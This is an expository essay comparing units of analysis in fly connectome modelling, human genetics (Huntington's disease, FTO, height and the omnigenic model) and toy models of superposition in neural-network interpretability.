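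In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an entire adult female fly brain. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) gives its size as 139,255 neurons and about 50 million chemical synapses. Researchers could then check whether the compass wiring was peculiar to one fly. Biswas and colleagues, cited by Yad and Nabila in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), examined the circuit in four connectomes and found that rescaling the connections of a couple of cell types could turn each one into an exact ring attractor.

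### What cell types save in parameters

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds. Modellers have to estimate those values, and there are far fewer to estimate if all neurons of a type share them.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the circuits that detect motion. Their network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. Neurons of the same type shared a resting voltage and a response speed. Connections from one given type to another shared a strength per synapse, so each connection's strength was proportional to its number of synapses. The same wiring repeated across 721 columns, each covering one point in the visual field. The model had 734 free parameters, roughly 130 for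 the neurons and 600 for the connections. Without the connectome, it would have needed well over a million.

The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to estimate motion in video clips, without giving them any recordings from flies, and compared the best ten with published measurements from 26 studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. The median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, while the single best model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are the cells that respond to particular directions of motion.

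Much of the accuracy in predicting preferences for light and dark came from the wiring itself. Models with the full connectome and random values for the free parameters also predicted these preferences accurately, but they predicted directions poorly. Cell types were necessary too. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged all the excitatory types into one, all the inhibitory types into another and the four mixed types into a third, the model did about as badly as one with random parameters. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and those of T5 into another, didn't hurt performance, so the anatomists' finest divisions weren't always needed.

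Training did not always produce the right mechanism. Across the 50 models, the average task error was 5.297 when the T4 cells that prefer upward motion in the fly also did so in the model, and hardly worse, at 5.316, when they preferred downward motion. A recording from that one cell type would be enough to rule out the models with the wrong preference, and would also correct the predictions for two of its input types.

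Cell types make up for one disadvantage of biology by saving the fly modeller from having to estimate values that an interpretability researcher can read directly. They also reduce the number of things to explain, in this case from 45,669 neurons to 64 types. Olah pointed out that image classifiers that repeat the same neuron at every position offer a similar reduction.

Wiring can also suggest what a cell type does before anyone records from it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used connections alone to predict that six types of visual neuron belong to a circuit for seeing form. He expects wiring diagrams to become the starting point for many investigations.

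### A microprocessor and a worm

A complete list of a system's parts and connections may not explain how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I. They had a perfect wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could simulate every one.

Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two games, so a naive researcher might have concluded that one of them was a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording called that finding "grossly misleading", because these transistors carry out simple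 operations, such as parts of an addition, that only some games need when starting up.

Analysing the wiring did not explain the chip either. An algorithm had sorted transistors from part of the chip into types by their connections, and some of the groups had a common job, such as storing a value. But the chip contains only one physical kind of transistor, and the groups revealed little about how it processes instructions.

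The nematode worm *C. elegans* illustrates a similar point in a living animal. Biologists mapped the wiring of its few hundred neurons decades ago, yet they still cannot fully explain its behaviour. Jonas and Kording note that damaging a single neuron can noticeably change the worm's behaviour, but such an experiment has the same weakness as removing a transistor. The wiring map has still been useful. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that one mathematical analysis of the map rediscovered several known circuits, and that other researchers have used it to build models of the worm's whole brain. The map alone was not enough to build these models, so the researchers also fitted them to recordings of neural activity.

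Jonas and Kording made some of these replies themselves. They warned against generalizing from processors to brains, which have hundreds of types of neuron, and said the wiring diagram had made their simulation possible. They thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also wrote that if researchers could guess the right structure, testing it would be reasonably easy.

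The fly experiments met both conditions. The researchers studied one variable, heading, and theorists had already described a mechanism that could hold it. Turner-Evans and colleagues blocked the PEN neurons to test a specific prediction, and part of that prediction failed, which gave them something to correct. The objection is stronger for parts of the brain that nobody has a theory of, and it also applies to artificial networks, despite researchers' access to them.

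### Predicting activity from wiring in 2026

Modellers have recently tested how much wiring alone can predict. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation in which 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord controlled a simulated body. Its designers kept every parameter at the value published for an earlier model of the brain. Experiments confirmed most of that model's predictions about which neurons drive feeding and grooming. The designers traced the new simulation's failures to two things missing from the wiring diagram, an electrical synapse and the brain's ongoing activity.

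To show that wiring matters, researchers often compare a model built on real wiring with one built on shuffled wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, found that this test is biased because modellers tend to adjust the unmeasured values until the real wiring works, then use the same values for the shuffled version. Liu also tried tuning each version separately, and tuning each within limits set by independent measurements. The heading circuit passed all three tests, because only the real layout could sustain a bump. A claim about the mushroom body, which the fly uses to learn about smells, failed the third test, where the real wiring was 0.09 less accurate than one kind of shuffled wiring. It had been 0.09 more accurate in the first two. When Liu set the mix of active cells to match imaging data, the real-wiring model could not learn at all, which suggests that the model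 was wrong.

Yad and Nabila obtained less reassuring results for the compass. They trained networks with the wiring of four flies to remember a heading, and most did so to within 2 degrees. Strengthening or weakening all the connections by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. When they transferred a trained network's settings to another fly's wiring, the typical error was 82 to 92 degrees, about what guessing would give. An earlier study by Yad also found that networks trained on shuffled wiring could hold a heading, though they stored it on a distorted loop. Liu's networks could not hold one with shuffled wiring, possibly because Liu searched over only a few physiological values, while training adjusts more of a network.

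A living brain is unlikely to keep its synapses accurate to within 1%, so these trained models probably lack whatever keeps the real compass stable. Other models are more tolerant. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* cites one, built from the bridge's catalogued cell types, that reproduced the ring's behaviour over a wide range of parameters. Training with added noise made Yad and Nabila's networks more robust but less precise. They then transferred these networks from one map to another and readjusted about 30 values, one for each cell type. Readjusting reduced the typical error from 45 to 8 degrees when the two maps came from the same fly and differed only in how weak connections had been filtered. Between different flies, the error fell only from 88 to 57 degrees.

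### Cell types as a starting point

Anatomists could recognize EPG and PEN neurons by their shape and position before knowing their function. But shape and position did not reveal every useful division. Hulse and colleagues note that the two kinds of PEN neuron look identical under a light microscope. Physiologists first told them apart by their activity, much as Kanwisher and colleagues drew the border of the face area from its responses.

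Recordings linked the cells to heading, and experiments that blocked PEN neurons or overwrote the bump provided causal evidence for that link. This evidence is stronger for the fly than for the face area, because experimenters could intervene on a cell type and compare the result with a model of how the circuit works. The cells still use a population code, as in the face patches, but they lie around a physical ring in the order of the headings they represent, which made the code unusually easy to find.

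Neurons can be matched between flies well in the compass but less reliably elsewhere. Yad and Nabila matched neurons from different flies by their wiring. In the two flies with independent labels, they placed every EPG and PEN neuron in the correct segment of the bridge, and 83% of the neurons of a related type. Across the central brain, researchers using FlyWire could not reliably find about a third of the cell types proposed from the first large map. Even a perfect match doesn't show which heading a neuron represents. Seelig and Jayaraman found that the angle between the bump and the stripe differed between flies and occasionally changed between trials, so the same EPG neuron can represent different headings in two flies looking at the same scene.

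## Gene loci: from Huntington's disease to body height

A position in the genome is easier to match between individuals than a brain region or a neuron. Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion letters, each of which is A, C, G or T. Two people's sequences are so alike that software can line up almost any stretch of one with the corresponding stretch of the other. Geneticists define a locus as a position in a standard sequence called the reference genome. Some people have extra or missing letters at a given position, but geneticists can still locate it from the letters on either side.

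A geneticist can therefore compare people at a locus without knowing what it does. Gusella, who helped find the Huntington's disease gene, pointed out in the 1980s that markers could come from stretches of DNA with no known function. The most common kind of marker is a single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a position where people differ by one DNA letter. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) tested the same 1,385,132 SNPs across 281 studies.

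### Huntington's disease: from a marker to a mechanism

Huntington's disease kills neurons, usually from midlife onwards, and causes jerky movements, rigidity and dementia. One faulty copy of a gene is enough to cause it. In 1980 nobody knew which gene that was or what protein it made, so researchers set out to find its position first.

They did this by studying how families pass on DNA. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome, and the copies swap segments when the body makes eggs or sperm. A swap rarely separates two loci that are close together, so a child usually inherits both from the same copy. *Genetic linkage of the Huntington's disease gene to a DNA marker* explains that how often two loci separate is a measure of the distance between them. If a marker and the disease separated in 2 of 100 children, the marker would be much closer to the gene than if they separated in 40.

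In 1983 Gusella, Wexler and others reported a marker on chromosome 4 that families passed on together with Huntington's disease. The marker only narrowed the search to a region of the chromosome. It took until 1993 to isolate the gene, an effort that involved 58 researchers in six groups, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

The gene, called huntingtin, contains the letters CAG repeated many times in a row. Most people inherit 15 to 30 repeats. Everyone with the disease has inherited at least 36, usually 40 to 50, and people with more repeats tend to develop symptoms earlier. The extra repeats alter the protein, and *Somatic CAG repeat expansion in blood associates with biomarkers of neurodegeneration* (2025) describes the altered protein as the presumed cause of the damage. But the gene alone didn't explain why carriers stay healthy for decades, or why some neurons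 die and others survive.

Measuring repeats in single cells provided part of the answer. *The breaking point where repeat expansion triggers neuronal collapse in Huntington's disease* (Flower and Tabrizi, 2025) describes work by Handsaker and colleagues on the striatum, the brain region the disease damages most. The repeats in each neuron grow throughout life, at first by less than one CAG a year. *A shared DNA-repeat toxicity threshold, reached somatically at cell-type-specific rates* (Kashin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the later stages. Growth speeds up after about 90 repeats. At about 150, the neuron starts to lose the pattern of gene activity that distinguishes its cell type. It later switches on genes that are normally silent, and soon dies.

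Kashin and colleagues examined more than 130,000 cell nuclei from the cerebral cortex of eight people who had died with Huntington's disease. They found the same threshold of about 150 repeats in every type of projection neuron, but some types reached it far more often than others. In the anterior cingulate cortex, 43% of the neurons of one deep-layer type had passed 100 repeats, compared with 0.5% of a type in layer 4. A neuron's type predicted its repeat growth much better than its location did. Across one donor's cortex, growth varied up to 18-fold between neuron subtypes but only 1.3-fold between cortical areas.

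Kashin and colleagues conclude that crossing the threshold is necessary and sufficient to start the damage. They could measure each cell only once, after death, so they inferred this order of events by comparing cells with different numbers of repeats. A drug that kept the repeats below 150 would test the conclusion more directly.

Forty-three years after geneticists found the locus, patients still have no approved treatment that slows Huntington's disease. The treatments closest to approval aim to lower the amount of huntingtin protein. The news site HDBuzz reports in *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* that US regulators agreed in November 2026 to review AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons deliver directly into the brain and that could be the first to win approval. After three years, treated patients seemed to have declined more slowly than expected, but the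 main comparison was with similar people in an observational study, not a placebo group. The four-year results were also positive overall, according to HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*, though Bell (2026), in *UniQure tumbles with latest data for Huntington's gene therapy*, reports that they disappointed investors. Other researchers are trying to stop the repeats from growing, as HDBuzz's *EHDN 2026 Part 1* describes.

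### FTO: the right position and the wrong gene

Most traits depend on many loci, so they don't follow a simple pattern in families. Geneticists study them with genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test SNPs across the genome one at a time. For example, to study weight, they check at each SNP whether people with one letter are heavier on average than people with the other. With a million tests, many associations would arise by chance, so geneticists usually accept only those with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million.

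People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a GWAS usually points to a block of variants rather than a single one. The strongest common association with obesity is a block of 89 variants in the gene *FTO*. They lie in two introns, stretches that a cell cuts out before using a gene's instructions to make protein. None of them changes the FTO protein, but researchers reasonably suspected that they changed how much of it cells make. According to *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression and BMI*, fasting lowered the gene's activity in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control appetite, and altering the gene's activity there changed how much mice ate.

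In 2015 Claussnitzer and colleagues traced the effect to two other genes on the same chromosome, *IRX3* and *IRX5*. Their main steps were:

1. They compared the block with maps of active DNA in 127 kinds of tissue and cell. *Systematic assays and resources for the functional annotation of non-coding variants* reports that this revealed a likely enhancer, a stretch of DNA that controls genes from a distance. It was 12,800 letters long and active in fat cells.
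2. Data on gene activity directed them to pre-adipocytes, immature cells that can become white fat cells, which store fat, or beige ones, which burn it to produce heat.
3. They looked for genes whose activity varied with the variants, and for places that the enhancer touches when DNA folds up in the cell. These led to *IRX3* and *IRX5*.
4. They narrowed the 89 variants to one, rs1421085, where the risk version has a C in place of a T. Laber and Cox (2015), in *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans*, describe this as the causal variant. The C disrupts a binding site for a protein that normally keeps *IRX3* and *IRX5* in check, so both become more active and more of the cells develop into white fat.
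5. They reduced the activity of *IRX3* and *IRX5* in fat cells from people at high risk. As *An Increase in the Omega-6/Omega-3 Fatty Acid Ratio Increases the Risk* reports, the cells began producing heat again.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* (2023) found that beige fat cells with the risk variant produced less heat, and cites work in which mice without *IRX5* stayed lean on a high-fat diet. But *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* reports the opposite effect for *IRX3*. Researchers also haven't agreed on where in the body the variant matters most. One mouse study pointed to *IRX3* in the hypothalamus and another to *IRX3* in fat. *Irx3 and Irx5* (2021) studies the two genes' role in producing new neurons in the hypothalamus.

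The locus was correct throughout, but researchers wrongly assumed that a variant inside a gene must act through that gene. This problem is widespread because most GWAS variants do not alter a protein, and some are far from any gene.

### Height and its 12,111 associations

One locus determines who gets Huntington's disease, while height depends on many. Yengo and colleagues combined data from about 5.4 million people and found 12,111 SNPs independently associated with height. Together these explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, an average of roughly 0.003% each.

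The associations clustered in 7,209 segments, averaging about 90,000 letters, that cover about 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, SNPs in these segments accounted for essentially all the variation that common SNPs can explain. When Yengo and colleagues drew similar segments around randomly chosen SNPs with comparable properties, those segments accounted for only about 27% of that variation. Associations also clustered near 462 genes already known to cause disorders of skeletal growth. The densest cluster, 25 associations within 100,000 letters of one another, was near one of these genes, *ACAN*.

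Larger samples mostly added more loci. When Yengo and colleagues re-analysed earlier data, they found 240 associations in a study of 130,010 people and 2,794 in one of about 700,000. But the broad groups of genes that stood out, such as those for skeletal growth, were much the same at every sample size, and about 250,000 people were enough to detect them. The last few million participants therefore added relatively little to what researchers knew about which biological processes affect height, though they helped more with predicting it.

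### The omnigenic model

Geneticists have long accepted that many small effects can add up. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* (2024) credits R. A. Fisher with showing in 1918 that many genes, each inherited in the simple way Mendel described, could together produce a smoothly varying trait such as height. His model doesn't explain why so many genes would affect one trait.

Boyle, Li and Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model as an explanation in 2017. They observed that the variants associated with a trait are spread across a large share of the genes active in the relevant tissue, not only those with an obvious role in the trait. In their model, a small number of core genes act on the trait directly. Other active genes, called peripheral genes, affect it by changing the activity of core genes, often through several intermediate genes. Genes in a cell regulate one another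 so extensively that almost any active gene will have some effect on a core gene.

Peripheral genes can explain most of the variation even if each has a tiny effect, because there are so many of them. *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* puts the ratio of peripheral to core genes at 100 to 1 or more. If each peripheral gene accounts for one twentieth as much variation as a core gene, a hundred of them account for five times as much as one core gene.

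A simpler explanation is that many traits combine several others, each with its own genetics. Diabetes, for example, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021), written partly by the omnigenic model's proposers, argues that this cannot be the whole explanation, because even blood urate level, a much simpler trait, depends on a very large number of variants.

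Critics say the omnigenic model oversimplifies complex traits and puts too much emphasis on finding core genes, according to *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction*. The boundary between core and peripheral genes is also hard to draw, since it depends on what counts as acting directly. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* raises a problem for explaining a trait locus by locus, because if nearly every gene has some effect, identifying one more causal variant may explain very little. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* (2026), however, calls the model "now well-supported".

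The height study counts against the strongest version. Its proponents expected that a large enough GWAS would implicate practically every gene and region, and earlier estimates suggested that most windows of 100,000 letters contributed to height. Yengo and colleagues instead traced nearly all of the common-variant effect to about a fifth of the genome. This result is compatible with a weaker version, in which thousands of genes matter and most act indirectly. Testing that version requires knowing which genes regulate which others, and until recently geneticists had little such information for human cells.

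### Switching off genes one at a time

A method called Perturb-seq now supplies some of this information. Researchers use a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene in each of many cells, then measure the activity of each cell's other genes. *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota, Spence and colleagues, 2025) combined a Perturb-seq screen of 9,498 genes with genetic data from more than 450,000 people in the UK Biobank.

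They focused on the average amount of haemoglobin in a person's red blood cells. For each gene x, they had two numbers. γₓ is how much inheriting a broken copy of x changes this trait, and βₓ is how much turning down x changes the activity of *HBA1*, a gene for part of the haemoglobin molecule. If x affects the trait by regulating *HBA1*, the two numbers should tend to have the same sign, because if losing x lowers *HBA1* activity, it should also lower haemoglobin.

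Across all the genes, γₓ and βₓ were positively correlated (p = 3 × 10⁻⁷). Seven of the ten genes with the largest effects on the trait also had a detectable effect on *HBA1*, and all seven effects were in the predicted direction. The omnigenic model predicts this pattern if *HBA1* is a core gene. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value does not show that regulation of *HBA1* explains most of the trait.

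Ota and colleagues judged that a complete map of which genes regulate which was probably out of reach with such data, so they grouped genes whose activity rises and falls together into 60 programs, such as one for making haemoglobin. They then estimated how each gene affected each program and how each program affected the trait. In October 2026, *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* addressed the harder problem of separating a gene's direct effects on other genes from effects that pass through intermediates. It used a genome-wide screen in the same type of cell but did not connect the results to traits.

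What a screen can explain depends heavily on the cell type. This one used K562 cells, a leukaemia line related to the precursors of red blood cells, and helped explain three red-cell traits but hardly any of the genetics of white-cell counts. It also showed links to body-mass index and to a growth hormone signal in the blood, apparently because genes that control cell division work similarly in many tissues. But a geneticist who has a locus usually still needs to find the right cell type, as Claussnitzer and colleagues did for *FTO*.

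### Pleiotropy and polysemantic neurons

A gene or locus is pleiotropic if it affects several traits. *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* makes the stronger claim that no gene is specific to one trait. In the blood data, for example, most genes that raise the amount of haemoglobin per red cell also make the cells more uniform in size. But people with one broken copy of the gene *CAD* have both more haemoglobin per cell and more variation in cell size.

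Pleiotropy resembles the polysemanticity of artificial neurons in that a list of everything associated with one gene or neuron may not reveal a single theme. But the causes can be quite different. In superposition, neurons are polysemantic because there are more features than neurons, whereas a gene with one biochemical function can affect many traits because other processes depend on that function. For instance, *CAD* encodes an enzyme, and a shortage of that enzyme could affect several stages of a blood cell's development.

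The more important difference is that a locus stays at the same place in the genome however many traits it affects. Geneticists can look up *CAD* in any person, add to the list of traits it affects, and compare their results with those of a laboratory that has never studied blood. A polysemantic neuron's number, like that of the car detector in InceptionV1, is useful only in copies of the same trained network.

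Geneticists also can't replace loci with a more convenient set of axes. Interpretability researchers can describe a layer by directions other than its neurons, and they lose nothing by doing so if the layer has no privileged basis. But parents pass on physical stretches of DNA, and a mutation changes letters at a particular place, so loci remain the units of inheritance even when they are poor units of explanation. For explanation, Ota and colleagues used 60 programs, which are weighted combinations of genes that an algorithm learned from the data, much like the directions in a sparse dictionary. The difference is that other laboratories can identify the genes in each program and turn them down individually.

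### What the addresses provided

The four questions have different answers for the three traits:

| | Huntington's disease | Obesity and *FTO* | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit available beforehand | a marker on chromosome 4 | SNPs across the genome | 1,385,132 SNPs |
| What tied function to it | inheritance in families, then the repeat itself | a GWAS, then experiments on fat cells | a GWAS of 5.4 million people |
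| What researchers found inside | a repeat that grows within neurons | a switch for two other genes | 12,111 associations, most without a known mechanism |
| Match between individuals | same locus, different repeat lengths | same locus, T or C | same loci, but predictions transfer poorly |

Loci have their clearest advantage over regions and cells in matching, but the height data show a limit. Predictions from the 12,111 SNPs explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only about 10% among people of mainly African ancestry. Yengo and colleagues attribute most of this loss to differences in how common the variants are and in which neighbouring variants people inherit together. A SNP in a GWAS is often only a marker for a nearby causal variant, and it may be a good marker in one population but a poor one in another. At rs2463169, for example, the letter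 G was associated with greater height in people of African ancestry but had almost no association in Europeans. Yengo and colleagues could not tell whether G's effect differs between the two groups or whether G is a marker for something else.

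## A small network that stores more features than it has neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues first made up a set of features, then trained small networks to store them and looked at where each feature had ended up. Because they had the full list of features, they could check whether a network was storing more of them than it had dimensions. As far as they knew, nobody had unambiguously demonstrated a network doing this before.

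Parts of the idea are older. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) cite Smolensky's 1990 definition, under which a network uses superposition if its activity for "A and B" is the sum of its activities for A and for B. That definition allows any number of features, but interpretability researchers are mostly interested in the case where there are more features than neurons, and many still study it with Elhage and colleagues' network.

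### The model

The network's task is to copy a list of numbers through a space that is too small for it. Elhage and colleagues defined it in two lines:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so features become rarer as S approaches 1. W is a matrix of learned weights, and its column i gives the direction that represents feature i in the hidden space. Multiplying x by W scales each column by the value of its feature and adds the scaled columns to produce h, a list of m numbers, where m is smaller than n.

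Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each arrow. The bias b adds a learned constant to each output before the ReLU.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs. The experimenter sets Iᵢ, the importance of feature i. An error on a feature with importance 1 adds ten times as much to the loss as the same error on a feature with importance 0.1.

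In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before it. A version without the ReLU stored the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them. At first only the less important features shared dimensions, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At higher sparsity the most important features shared dimensions too.

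### Why rare features can share a dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network could use its hidden dimension for the first feature and always output 0 for the second. It would then be wrong whenever the second feature was present, so its expected squared error would be p.

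Alternatively, the two arrows could point in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the network misses both. The expected error is 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

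The ReLU is essential because each output must be zero when h has the wrong sign. Without it, the best linear readout would recover only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features were.

Elhage and colleagues trained many networks of this size while varying sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The network dropped that feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt. Their calculations suggest this is because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best solution jumps from one arrangement to another where their curves cross. Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the experiment and found one more outcome by solving a version without biases exactly. When both features are common and important, their arrows can point the same way, so the network confuses them.

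### Five features in two dimensions

With five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions, the network again stores only the two most important if the features are dense. If all five are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, it stores all of them, with arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart. The overlap between two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for other pairs. Suppose the features are numbered in order round the pentagon and every output has a bias of −0.309. The table gives each feature's reading before and after the bias and the ReLU, with the active features at full strength.

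| Active features | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | before | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 | after | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | before | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | after | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | before | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | after | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, only its output is nonzero. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and the bias removes the small positive ones. The bias also reduces feature 1's output to 0.69. Trained networks compensate with longer arrows. In this example, making the arrows about 20% longer and lowering the bias to match would bring the output back to 1.

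When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the active features. The arrows for features 1 and 3 lie on either side of feature 2's arrow, so their sum points along it. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the network recovers both correctly, because neighbouring features raise each other's outputs by exactly as much as the bias lowers them.

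This failure is rare when features are rarely active. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, a given pair is active together in one input in 10,000. Five of the ten pairs are harmful because they are not neighbours on the pentagon, so about one input in 2,000 contains a harmful pair and nothing else. About one input in 21 contains a single feature, so clean readings are roughly a hundred times as common as these failures. If each feature were active half the time, 81% of inputs would contain two or more, and the pentagon would be a poor way to store them.

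### Regular shapes and larger networks

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. For arrows of length 1, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with every arrow, including its own. In the pentagon, each feature gets 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²), or two fifths of a dimension, so the five features together use up both dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, no arrangement of five such arrows in a plane has a smaller total squared overlap.

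In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at a few such fractions, including three quarters for tetrahedra, two thirds for triangles and one half for opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues compared this to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere will spread out. They also thought the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Unequal features distort the shapes. If one feature in the pentagon becomes rare enough, the network drops it and arranges the other four in two opposite pairs.

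In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model with 10,000 features, an average of 50 active at once. In narrow networks, the features split into one group with arrows of ordinary length and another with arrows of almost zero length, even though every feature was equally frequent and important. Widening the network shrank the second group until it disappeared at a critical width. Beyond that width, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

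The critical width grew in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active. For 10,000 features and 50 active ones, k log(n/k) is about 265, and the critical width is a constant multiple of that. The same formula appears in compressed sensing, the study of how few measurements are enough to recover a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. Compressed sensing can use more complex recovery methods than the toy network, such as finding the list with the smallest total among all those that fit the measurements. The network has only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so Elhage and colleagues treated the compressed-sensing results as an upper limit on its superposition.

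Simple readouts can require a wider network. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) required that a weighted sum of the hidden values recover each feature to a fixed accuracy. They proved that the width must then grow almost with the square of k, the number of features active at once. Interference from the active features can add up in the same direction, so each overlap between features must be about k times smaller than the permitted error. Halving the overlaps takes roughly four times as many dimensions. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not help much.

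This result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding because the two groups set different standards. Garg and colleagues require an accurate reading for every possible combination of k features. Training minimizes average error, so a trained network can still read a rare combination inaccurately, such as features 1 and 3 in the pentagon. Even under the stricter standard, the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the width, provided few are active at once.

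### Giving the hidden layer its own axes

This first model has no privileged basis. Rotating every arrow by the same amount changes W to OW, where O is the rotation. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, and (OW)ᵀ(OW) equals WᵀW, so the network behaves the same whatever the pentagon's angle.

Elhage and colleagues then applied a ReLU to the hidden values as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx). The pentagon no longer works. If feature 1 lies along the first axis, feature 4 has two negative coordinates and disappears. Feature 5 becomes (0.31, 0), which is identical to a weak feature 1. Rotating the pentagon can't fix this, because at most two of its five arrows fit in the quarter of the plane that has no negative coordinates.

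In networks of this second kind, features lined up with neurons. With ten features and five neurons, many neurons represented a single feature when features were common, and more of them became polysemantic as features grew rarer. Some networks had both kinds of neuron. But copying a list requires no nonlinearity, and training produced networks that bypassed the hidden ReLU where possible. When the hidden layer had a bias, for example, training made it positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues needed a different task to study a hidden layer whose nonlinearity is useful.

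### Computing with crowded features

A network stores a feature when it preserves the feature's value, and computes one when it produces a value that was not in the input. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* defines a layer as computing in superposition when it produces more features than it has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value as the function for the network to compute. Two neurons can compute it exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features separately. The researchers gave a 40-neuron network 100 features, which could now be negative. When the features were sparse enough, neurons handled several at once, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

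One of the network's tricks is to let two features share a neuron with unequal weights, then cancel the larger of the resulting errors. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and sends its activity to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. If B is −1, the neuron's activity is ½, so B's output correctly receives 1 and A's output wrongly receives ¼. If A is 1, the activity is 2, so A's output correctly receives 1 but B's output wrongly receives 4. A second neuron therefore strongly inhibits B's output whenever A is positive, which pushes B's output below zero, and the output ReLU sets it to zero.

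*Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that this network's hidden layer is narrower than its input, making it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from simply compressing a task through a bottleneck. Such distinctions also mattered for a later toy model, in which Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features. The network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so they inferred that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues then found that a connection bypassing the neurons had mixed other features into the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

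In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass and changed the loss. The network learned only half of the 100 features when trained on the usual squared error, but learned all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½ when errors are squared, but four times as much when they are raised to the fourth power, so training on the fourth power spreads the error out.

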